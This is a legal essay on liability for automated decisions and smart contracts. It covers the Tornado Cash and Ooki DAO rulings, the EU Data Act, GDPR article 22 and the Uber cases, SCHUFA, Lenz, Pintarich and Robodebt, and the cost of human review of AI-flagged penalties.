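*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that pools many people's cryptocurrency and lets each person withdraw the same amount to a new address, which makes the money hard to trace. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up their ability to change the main contracts, in a procedure with more than 1,000 volunteers. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Six users, including Joseph Van Loon, challenged the sanctions.

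The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the unchangeable contracts were not property. Property is something a person can own, and an owner can normally stop others from using it. Nobody could stop anyone from using these contracts, which kept running after the Treasury imposed sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

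The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts. A contract needs at least two parties, and a person who deposited money in Tornado Cash had no other party to contract with. The Treasury had compared the programs to vending machines, but a vending machine has an owner who offers the drinks for sale.

This reasoning does not undermine the wholesaler's sale, even if nobody can change the program that held his $10,000, because he and the seller are the parties and used the program to carry out their bargain. The ruling is more worrying for someone who loses money in a program that no one runs, because perhaps no one promised him anything. But the judges were interpreting a sanctions statute and did not decide whether a developer could be liable for carelessly writing such a program.

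The result changes when a group keeps control. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued over a platform for trading with borrowed money. The company bZeroX had built the platform and in 2021 handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose token holders could vote on how to run the platform and change its code. The CFTC alleged that one founder had promoted the handover as a way to avoid regulation.

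The DAO had no office or registered representative, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on its website and a post in its online forum. Several industry groups objected that a DAO was a technology and could not be sued, but Judge William Orrick disagreed in December 2022. Under California law, an unincorporated association is a group of people who share a purpose and act under a common name, where fairness requires the law to recognise them as an entity. He found that the token holders met this definition because they governed the platform by voting.

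Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment ordering it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The ruling carries less weight because no opponent had tested the CFTC's case in full. The judgment was also against the association and did not require each holder to pay.

The CFTC counted as members only the token holders who had voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would punish people for taking part in governance, including someone who voted once on an unrelated matter. Her criticism is serious, but the alternatives also have problems. Counting every holder would include people who bought the token as an investment and never influenced anything, and counting nobody would let a business escape the law by replacing its managers with a vote. In a separate case over a theft from the same platform, another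 California judge allowed customers to argue that the token holders were partners. If they were, each could be personally liable for the customers' losses.

An AI agent could make its user a member of such a group without his noticing. If he lets the agent manage his tokens and it votes on a proposal, the vote counts as his act under the ordinary rules of attribution. On the CFTC's theory, that vote would make him a member.

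### The EU's stop and reset requirement

A developer who wants to avoid responsibility therefore has a reason to give up control, while a user who fears a faulty payment wants someone to be able to stop it. The EU's Data Act requires a way to stop some smart contracts.

Article 36 covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. For example, a car manufacturer might use one to release a vehicle's repair data to a garage whenever the garage pays a fee. The article doesn't cover the wholesaler's program, because that program pays for goods. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*, the duty falls on the vendor of the application or, if there is none, on a person who deploys smart contracts for others as a business. The duty has applied since 12 September 2025 (Simmons & Simmons, *Regulating Data*, 2026).

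The vendor must provide a way to end or interrupt transactions safely. Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act for smart contract* quotes the central requirement for internal functions that can "reset or instruct the contract to stop". The program must also resist errors and manipulation, control access, preserve its records and match the agreement it carries out. The vendor assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration.

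A developer can meet the stop requirement by adding a pause function that works only with certain keys, such as both parties' keys. Recital 104 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, supports this design because it describes interruption as implying the parties' mutual consent. But a party who profits from a fault has little reason to consent. Giving the key to a neutral third person would solve this problem, but the parties would have to trust that person.

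Stopping a program also does not reverse what it has already done. Under a similar rule, pausing the wholesaler's program would have saved his $10,000 only if someone had noticed the false delivery report before the seller's software requested payment. A delay of a day or two between the report and the payment would make the pause far more useful. Once the money has moved, he needs a court to get it back, and the recital leaves ordinary contract and consumer law in place for that.

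The European Commission proposed deleting article 36 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, kept the deletion in a draft of 29 May 2026. That draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), gives three reasons: there are no agreed standards for terms such as "robustness", vendors do not know how to assess their compliance, and a stop function may be impossible on a blockchain that nobody can alter.

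In his *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* for the European Parliament, Benifei (2026) opposes the deletion and argues that users would lose minimum safeguards for security and control. He accepts that the legal uncertainty needs fixing. His position is the better one on the unclear wording, which legislators could define instead of removing. The conflict with unchangeable blockchains is harder to fix, because a rule that requires a stop function excludes programs that nobody can stop. Legislators have to decide whether that exclusion is worth the burden on developers.

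The Omnibus has not yet removed or changed article 36. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two must negotiate a final text. Another part of the Omnibus, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, but it did not change the Data Act's rules on smart contracts. Until the EU adopts the data part, vendors must build in a way to stop their smart contracts.

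## Automated penalties imposed by companies

The wholesaler chose to lock $10,000 in a smart contract and could check its conditions first. A trader who loses his marketplace account doesn't make a similar choice, because the company that closes it usually relies on terms he accepted before anything went wrong, often years before.

### From accepted terms to a suspended account

Suppose the seller lets the wholesaler cancel the midnight order for 5,000 units. The marketplace where they trade uses its own AI agent to police its customers:

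1. Two years earlier, the wholesaler clicked "I agree" on terms that let the marketplace suspend a trader for "abusive ordering" and charge 5% of the value of any order he abusively cancels.
2. The agent detects a cancelled $100,000 order from a trader who normally spends $10,000, and flags the account.
3. It classifies the order as abusive.
4. It suspends the account and takes $5,000 from his balance.
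5. It emails him a notice with a link to an appeal form.

The wholesaler agreed only to the first step, which lets the marketplace penalise him if he orders abusively. The agent's classification does not prove that he did. If a court later finds that the order resulted from a malfunction, not abuse, the marketplace broke the contract by suspending him. Quoine lost its case in Singapore for much the same reason.

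Many companies avoid this risk by writing terms that let them act when a trader is abusive "in our opinion". It then matters less whether the opinion is correct, but courts may still examine how the company reached it. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared at sea, and his contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in his employer's opinion, he had died by his own wilful act. BP decided he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court held, three to two, that BP could not rely on that opinion because it had not properly weighed how unlikely suicide was.

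Courts expect more of an employer than of a business dealing with another business. Even so, a marketplace that lets an AI agent form its opinion should be able to show which facts the agent considered. The seller's agreement to the cancellation was plainly relevant, so if the agent never looked for it, the wholesaler has a good argument.

### Limits on what the terms can authorise

A company can sometimes enforce an automated charge against a person who never spoke to anyone. Barry Beavis left his car at a retail park in Chelmsford, where signs allowed two hours' free parking and warned of an £85 charge for staying longer. Number-plate cameras recorded that he overstayed by 56 minutes. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that he had accepted the terms by parking there and had to pay. It found that the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other shoppers and that £85 was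 not out of proportion to that interest.

The wholesaler's $5,000 penalty is harder to defend. A marketplace has an interest in discouraging cancellations, but this seller agreed to the cancellation and had not shipped anything. American courts also refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss.

Consumers have further protection in the EU, where an unfair standard term does not bind them. A term can be unfair because it omits procedural safeguards, as in two German cases against Facebook. Facebook had deleted users' posts about migrants and temporarily restricted their accounts under its hate speech rules. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that Facebook could set such rules, but held its terms on deletion and blocking invalid because they did not commit it to telling users about a deletion at least afterwards and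 about a planned block beforehand, giving reasons, and deciding again after hearing the user's reply. Facebook therefore had no contractual power to delete the posts, and the court ordered it to restore them.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated penalties even when a company's terms allow them. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Closing the account through which someone earns a living is easily significant enough, but a one-day ban from a games forum probably isn't.

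Although the article speaks of a "right", the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition in principle. As the law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the individual therefore does not have to invoke it. A company may make a solely automated decision only under one of three exceptions:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with that person.
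- **Legislation:** EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- **Consent:** the person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to present their side and to contest the decision.

A company cannot rely on the contract exception just by mentioning automated decisions in its terms, because companies could then easily avoid the rule. The automation must be necessary for the contract, and European data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly. If an employee could practically make the decision, automation is hard to describe as necessary. The Digital Omnibus would make the exception available even when a person could have decided, but the EU has not adopted that change.

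Consent is no easier for a platform to rely on. Clicking "I agree" on a long set of terms is not explicit consent to automated penalties, and a driver who must agree or lose his work is hardly free to refuse.

Article 22 protects only natural persons. A sole trader could use it against a marketplace that suspended him, but the wholesaler's company could not.

### The Uber drivers and the team in Kraków

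The best-known rulings on article 22 penalties came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023, in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Part of the litigation concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber told each of them that the decision was final, but described the alleged conduct to only one of them.

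Uber's software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm summary. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's information and confirm or rule out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a note on the first round of the case, adds that the two employees had to agree. The procedure was careful on paper, and the lower court accepted it as human decision-making.

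The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. It said Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers who had been warned and temporarily blocked, then spoken to by the review team before it decided whether to close their accounts. The team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

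The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

Interviewing a driver is good evidence of human judgment but does not guarantee it. An employee could confirm the automated flag regardless of what the driver said, while another could study the route data and find an innocent explanation without calling the driver. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the guidelines of European data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber had trouble proving that its reviewers had exercised judgment. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers needs records of what they examined and which flags they rejected.

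The court also held that Uber had to tell the three drivers which factors were behind the decisions and how much weight they carried. Uber argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court found that those concerns did not justify a complete refusal. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

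Metikoš criticises the court for granting a right to an explanation only when the decision was solely automated. A company that adds a genuine human reviewer therefore no longer owes an explanation under this provision, even if an algorithm largely determined the decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020.

A breach of article 22 of the GDPR does not automatically reopen a driver's account. The GDPR provides for fines and compensation, but national law determines whether an unlawful decision still ends a contract. In the Netherlands and Germany, an act that breaks a statutory prohibition can be void or voidable, so a driver can argue that his contract never validly ended.

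### An €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. The case began when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings. France's regulator, CNIL, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions involved no human intervention.

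Uber said it would appeal the fine, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company denied ever having automated permanent removals and said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

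The fine comes to more than €6.5 million for each of those 126 drivers, but that comparison is too favorable to Uber. The count covers only one of the five years and excludes temporary suspensions, and the regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover. The treatment of temporary suspensions may matter most to other platforms. A driver loses income while suspended, even if an employee later restores his account.

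### When a score counts as the decision

Companies mostly cannot avoid article 22 by having one firm's software produce a score and another firm act on it, following the CJEU's ruling in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A lender refused credit to a consumer because of her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score.

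According to National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because any harm came from the lender's independent choice. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

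The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the consumer could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. The ruling did not ban credit scores, and SCHUFA could still rely on an exception. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether national law supplied one, but expressed serious doubts about the German provision.

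The reasoning in SCHUFA could also apply to a provider that rents out a fraud-detection agent. If a marketplace suspends nearly every sole trader the agent flags, the provider may be making decisions under article 22 of the GDPR, even though contract law would attribute each suspension to the marketplace. Having an employee approve the flags does not obviously change this, since the lenders that used SCHUFA's scores also had employees.

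A high rate of agreement is only a warning sign, because reviewers would also agree with a very accurate system nearly all the time. To test whether reviewers catch mistakes, a company could mix in some cases it knows to be innocent and count how many they clear.

### The explanation a person can demand

*CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), the contract would have cost her €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, would not tell her enough about how it worked.

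The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. It did not have to disclose the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have been enough, because few customers could use one. The court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

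If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see.

The suggestion about different data is useful for AI agents because an agent's explanation of its reasoning may be unreliable. Suppose the marketplace has suspended a sole trader for a cancelled $100,000 order. It could run the case again with a $20,000 order, or with a note that the seller had agreed to cancel. If the agent then leaves the account open, the trader knows what to dispute. The marketplace should repeat each test several times, because an AI model can give different answers to the same case. If it does, that is a reason to doubt the penalty.

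### Laws that require a person

Two newer EU laws require human involvement more directly. The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, whether employed or self-employed. Under article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that harms the worker as much. Unlike article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent.

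The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people with the training and authority to override the system, and bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. This is a sensible response to the Uber rulings, since an employee who fears punishment for rejecting a flag is likely to approve it.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It is not yet clear how many did. The employment law alliance Ius Laboris was still tracking their progress in April, in *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), and the law firm CMS wrote in *From gig to guarantee* that Hungary had taken no steps. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a courier in a country that is late cannot simply cite article 10 against his platform, although the GDPR still protects him.

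The Digital Services Act (DSA) allows a platform to automate its first decision to penalize a user, but the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about penalties for content that is allegedly illegal or against the platform's terms. If the complaint is justified, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay.

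An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording leaves room for staff to supervise the system in general without examining every complaint, and notes that reviewing them all could take an enormous amount of labour. This is a fair reading of "supervision", but it would let a platform use one algorithm to decide appeals against decisions made by another. If staff only audited a sample each month, they would not help users whose cases fell outside it.

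| Law | Whom it protects | Where it requires a person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, article 22 | Individuals | In any decision with serious effects, unless an exception applies |
| Platform Work Directive, article 10 | Individuals who work through platforms | In every decision to restrict, suspend or end an account |
| DSA, article 20 | Users, including companies, whose content a platform penalises | In supervising the answers to complaints |

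The wholesaler's company fits none of these rows well. It is not an individual, and the marketplace penalised it for cancelling an order, not for anything it posted. If the marketplace had suspended it over a misleading product listing, article 20 would have applied.

### American terms and automated copyright notices

The United States has no general equivalent of article 22, so these disputes depend mostly on the contract. Many platforms reserve the right to suspend an account at any time and for any reason. A trader can argue that the platform broke a specific promise or acted in bad faith, but courts are reluctant to use a general duty of good faith to override a clear term. An arbitration clause may also keep the dispute out of court.

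Some statutes add protection for particular groups. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its specific reasons, so a consumer in the SCHUFA claimant's position would have had a right to an explanation from the lender. Since 2025, Seattle has required app companies to give many delivery workers notice and human review when deactivating their accounts.

Copyright law, by contrast, strengthens a private company's power to penalise. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that hosts users' videos can avoid liability for infringement if it promptly removes a video after the copyright holder complains. The holder's notice therefore changes the website's legal position, and the uploader may lose the video without having agreed to anything with the holder. The holder must state a good-faith belief that the law does not authorise the use. Anyone who knowingly makes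 a material misrepresentation in a notice is liable for damages.

In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, which enforced Prince's copyrights, included it in a notice to YouTube that listed more than 200 videos, and YouTube took it down. Lenz objected on 7 June, two days after YouTube told her about the removal. YouTube restored the video in mid-July, after she had found a lawyer and sent a second objection.

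An assistant in Universal's legal department, not software, judged the video at issue in *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2016), though people often cite the case as a ruling on automated takedown notices. He watched the video and decided that the song was "very much the focus". His guidelines did not mention fair use, the rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. The Ninth Circuit held that a copyright holder must consider fair use before sending a notice. It left a jury to decide whether Universal's review was enough, but the parties settled in 2018 before trial.

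The court's first opinion, from 2015, described computer algorithms as an apparently valid way to process large amounts of content. The judges deleted that passage in March 2016 (WilmerHale, *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision*, 2016), so the ruling neither approves nor forbids automated notices.

Automated takedown notices are awkward to defend. The test is subjective, so a copyright holder who sincerely but unreasonably believes that a video infringes is not liable. Software has no beliefs, so a court would have to ask what the company believed when it set the software to send notices. A company that knows its program checks only for matching music would struggle to show that it had considered fair use. Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, would have ruled against Universal on this ground without a trial, because a party that knows it never considered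 fair use knows it has no basis for its statement.

An AI agent that assesses whether a video is a parody or a review would strengthen the company's position. But the majority warned that "lip service" to fair use is not enough. An agent's log that contains the same two sentences about fair use for every video would help the uploader.

### Whether human review is worth its cost

Platforms automate because they are very large. In the first half of 2021, YouTube's Content ID, a private matching system that works alongside the statutory notices, generated more than 700 million copyright claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about 60% of those disputes, according to YouTube's own figures. The low dispute rate suggests that most claims were harmless or correct, but doesn't prove it, since some uploaders give up or fear a worse penalty if they argue. The high reversal rate shows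 that appeals are valuable to those who make them, but it is not an error rate for all claims.

Even an accurate system can penalise more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose a marketplace has a million traders, of whom 5,000 are fraudsters. If its agent flags 99% of the fraudsters and 1% of the honest traders, it will flag 4,950 fraudsters and 9,950 honest traders, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts will belong to honest people.

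If an employee spends ten minutes on each of these 14,900 flags, the work takes about 2,480 hours, or more than a year for one person. At thirty seconds each, it takes about three weeks, but an employee has only enough time to read the agent's summary and press "confirm". The pressure to save time therefore turns review into a formality, even if nobody decides that it should be one. The longer review is still worth the time if it saves thousands of honest traders from losing their accounts.

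Speed is a better argument for automating penalties than cost, because a fraudster can empty customers' accounts while his case waits for an employee to review it. Consistency is also an advantage when software applies fixed rules, since two employees may treat the same conduct differently. It is a weaker argument for AI agents, whose answers can vary too.

Human approval is impossible for some decisions. In a Dutch class action, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaks article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement. No employee could approve each fare while a passenger waits. If a court finds that these decisions affect drivers significantly enough, Uber will need one of the three exceptions, and the foundation argues that none applies. People could still set the pay formula and correct individual fares afterwards, which would help drivers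 more than having an employee approve thousands of fares an hour.

A suspension can usually wait a few minutes for a person to decide, and a permanent closure can wait for days. For traders like the wholesaler, a reasonable arrangement would let the agent freeze an account at once but end the freeze automatically after 48 hours unless an employee had heard from the trader and confirmed the freeze. The marketplace would then bear the consequences of its own delay. The Platform Work Directive requires a human decision even for the initial suspension of couriers and drivers, so their platforms will have to keep someone on duty at night.

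## Automated decisions by governments

A tax office's power to bind taxpayers comes from public law, mostly statutes, and they owe tax whether or not they agree to it. A marketplace that closes a trader's account, by contrast, can rely on terms the trader accepted.

Statutes normally give decision-making power to a named office-holder, such as a minister or a commissioner of taxation. One person can't decide every case, so many statutes allow delegation to staff. British courts also let civil servants act in a minister's name, under a principle from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The minister answers to Parliament for what the civil servants do.

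An official who uses a calculator still makes the decision. But suppose a statute lets a commissioner cancel interest if he is "satisfied" that this would be fair, and a program sorts the applications and sends out the answers. No official has formed a view on whether cancelling the interest would be fair, so a taxpayer who is refused could argue that nobody has exercised the power. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, therefore advises departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that an automated system needs express legislative authority before it makes a decision under a statute.

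### The letter that was not a decision

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office roughly A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, handled the request and discussed it with Pintarich by telephone. Pintarich asked him to put the terms in writing for the bank.

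Celantano typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter bearing the Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The office then told Pintarich that it was still considering the interest. By August it was demanding another A$361,222.47.

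Celantano testified that he had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax. He could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter.

Pintarich argued that the office had already cancelled most of the interest and could not decide the matter again. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, thought he had read the letter correctly, but they held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the letter announced a decision that nobody had made. He did not even believe he had the authority to cancel so much, although he had it.

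Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal work and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, the request was before him, and he deliberately caused the letter to go out. Kerr thought the case was no different from one in which an official dictates a letter, a typist gets it wrong, and the official signs it without checking. Some documents are too far-fetched to count as decisions, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher, but nothing about this letter should have made Pintarich suspicious.

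Kerr also thought the majority's test was becoming outdated. Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and in business, he wrote, "Machines make contracts with machines." He doubted the majority's expectation that such mix-ups would be rare, and his doubt looks more justified now that agencies can have software write individual letters as well as fill in templates.

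In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

### Why a company could not have disowned the letter

The wholesaler is bound by his $100,000 order even if he proves that nobody at his company thought about it, and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares. If a private lender had sent Pintarich the same letter, a court would have asked how a reasonable borrower would understand it. The lender could not have won by showing that its employee never read the letter.

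The lender could have argued instead that in Australia, as in England, a promise to accept less than the full debt does not normally bind the creditor unless the debtor gives something in return. But Pintarich borrowed money because of the letter, and that reliance would support an estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a promise that another person has reasonably relied on. The judges themselves raised contract and estoppel at his appeal hearing. When he then tried to add those arguments, all three held that it was too late, because the tax office might have brought different evidence if he had made them at the trial.

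He might have struggled even if he had raised them in time. Courts are reluctant to let an estoppel restrict a power that a statute gives to an official, because officials could otherwise expand their powers by making promises they had no authority to make. There is also an argument for protecting public money. Parliament had allowed the tax office to cancel interest only if it was satisfied that certain conditions were met, and nobody had considered whether they were.

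That is a good reason to let the office correct a mistake, but it doesn't justify making the taxpayer bear the whole cost of one he could not have discovered. Kerr pointed to a fairer route that the tax office had chosen not to take. An official can sometimes treat an earlier decision as having no effect if it contained a serious legal error. To use that route, the office would have had to show such an error, which is harder than showing that its employee did not read his own letter.

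The majority's reasoning can also work against the state. If a decision requires a mental process, then a demand that a program issues with no human involvement may not be a decision either, and the citizen could ignore it or ask a court to declare it ineffective. The majority accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue, so this argument would not always succeed, but it is strong enough that legislatures have reason to address it.

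### Statutes that treat a computer's output as a decision

Australia's usual method is a deeming provision, a clause that requires everyone to treat something as true for legal purposes. Section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which Kerr cited, treats a computer program's decisions, such as registering a business name, as the agency's decisions, so nobody has to look for a mental process.

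The Office of Parliamentary Counsel says such a clause should also identify who is ultimately responsible, usually a minister or the head of a department. The citizen then knows whose decision to challenge. This responsibility is largely formal, because a department head cannot review a million decisions, but it stops the department from blaming the program.

The guidance calls for more caution with decisions that require judging the individual case, such as whether someone has made "reasonable efforts" or is a "fit and proper person". An official with discretion must be willing to consider exceptions, which a program that only applies fixed criteria cannot do. The guidance does not rule out a clause that automates such decisions, but departments must take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for one.

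Germany does rule it out in its general law. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if both of these conditions hold:

- another legal provision permits it;
- the authority has no discretion and no "margin of appreciation", meaning room for an assessment that courts review only in part.

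A decision on whether it is fair to cancel interest would fail the second condition. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) found only a few practical examples of decisions that qualify, mainly broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registrations.

The ban on automating discretionary decisions does not separate easy cases from hard ones very well. Whether a "prevailing public interest" exists is a question with one legally correct answer, which a court can review in full, but few people would want a simple program to answer it. Conversely, an authority may formally have discretion when the facts leave it only one lawful option, and some German scholars would allow automation in that situation.

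German tax and welfare law have separate provisions. The tax code lets software assess a return unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. An official handles a return if a risk-detection system flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer requests it in a special section of the form. The last option takes little effort to provide and is sensible, because taxpayers often know their case is unusual before the authority does.

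An authority that automates a decision without permission acts unlawfully, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that scholars do not generally regard the decision as void. The citizen has to challenge it, and may still lose if the error made no difference to the result. But a decision that called for discretion may be void, because nobody exercised the judgement the law required.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general ban on solely automated decisions that the UK had kept from article 22 of the GDPR. The new rules, in force since February 2026, generally allow such decisions if the organisation tells the person affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision that uses sensitive data, such as health records, still needs explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. This restriction will matter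 to benefit offices, which handle many claims about illness and disability.

These rules govern personal data and do not give British officials any new power over citizens, which has to come from another statute. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the minister's decisions on benefits if one of the minister's officers is responsible for operating it.

### How averaging creates a false debt

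From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The program used simple arithmetic and no AI model. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income over longer periods, often a whole year. The program divided that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

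Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. To keep the figures simple, say the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. She claims only while she is out of work and reports her income correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

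| | What happened | What the program assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,275 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,800 | A$7,800 |
| Debt | None | A$5,525 |

Every figure the program received was accurate. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. That is least likely to be true of people who move in and out of work, who are also the people who claim unemployment benefit. She could disprove the assumption with payslips, but the government sometimes asked about jobs that people had left years earlier.

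In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken towards such a debt. The Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared the demand invalid because the averaged figures could not support a finding that she owed the money.

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which was already in force at the time, deems a decision by an authorised computer program to be the decision of the department's head. At most, this could make the program's output the department head's own decision, without making that decision correct. The demand would have been just as unlawful if the department head had worked out Amato's debt by hand from the same averages.

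A ban on automating discretion would not have prevented the scheme either, because calculating an overpayment has one right answer and requires no discretion. The fault was in the rule that people gave the program, and a lawyer could have found it before the first letter went out by comparing the rule with the statute.

### What Robodebt cost

In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, which it repaid. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the government paid another A$112 million for interest and legal costs. The government also agreed to declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made.

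A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the robodebt scheme was unlawful. Its findings led the claimants to appeal against their earlier settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

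### Reform in Australia

The royal commission also called for consistent legislation on automated decisions across government, which Australia does not yet have. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, which it summarised in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework for federal agencies, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

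Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation to reach a decision, and would let officials override the computer. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards.

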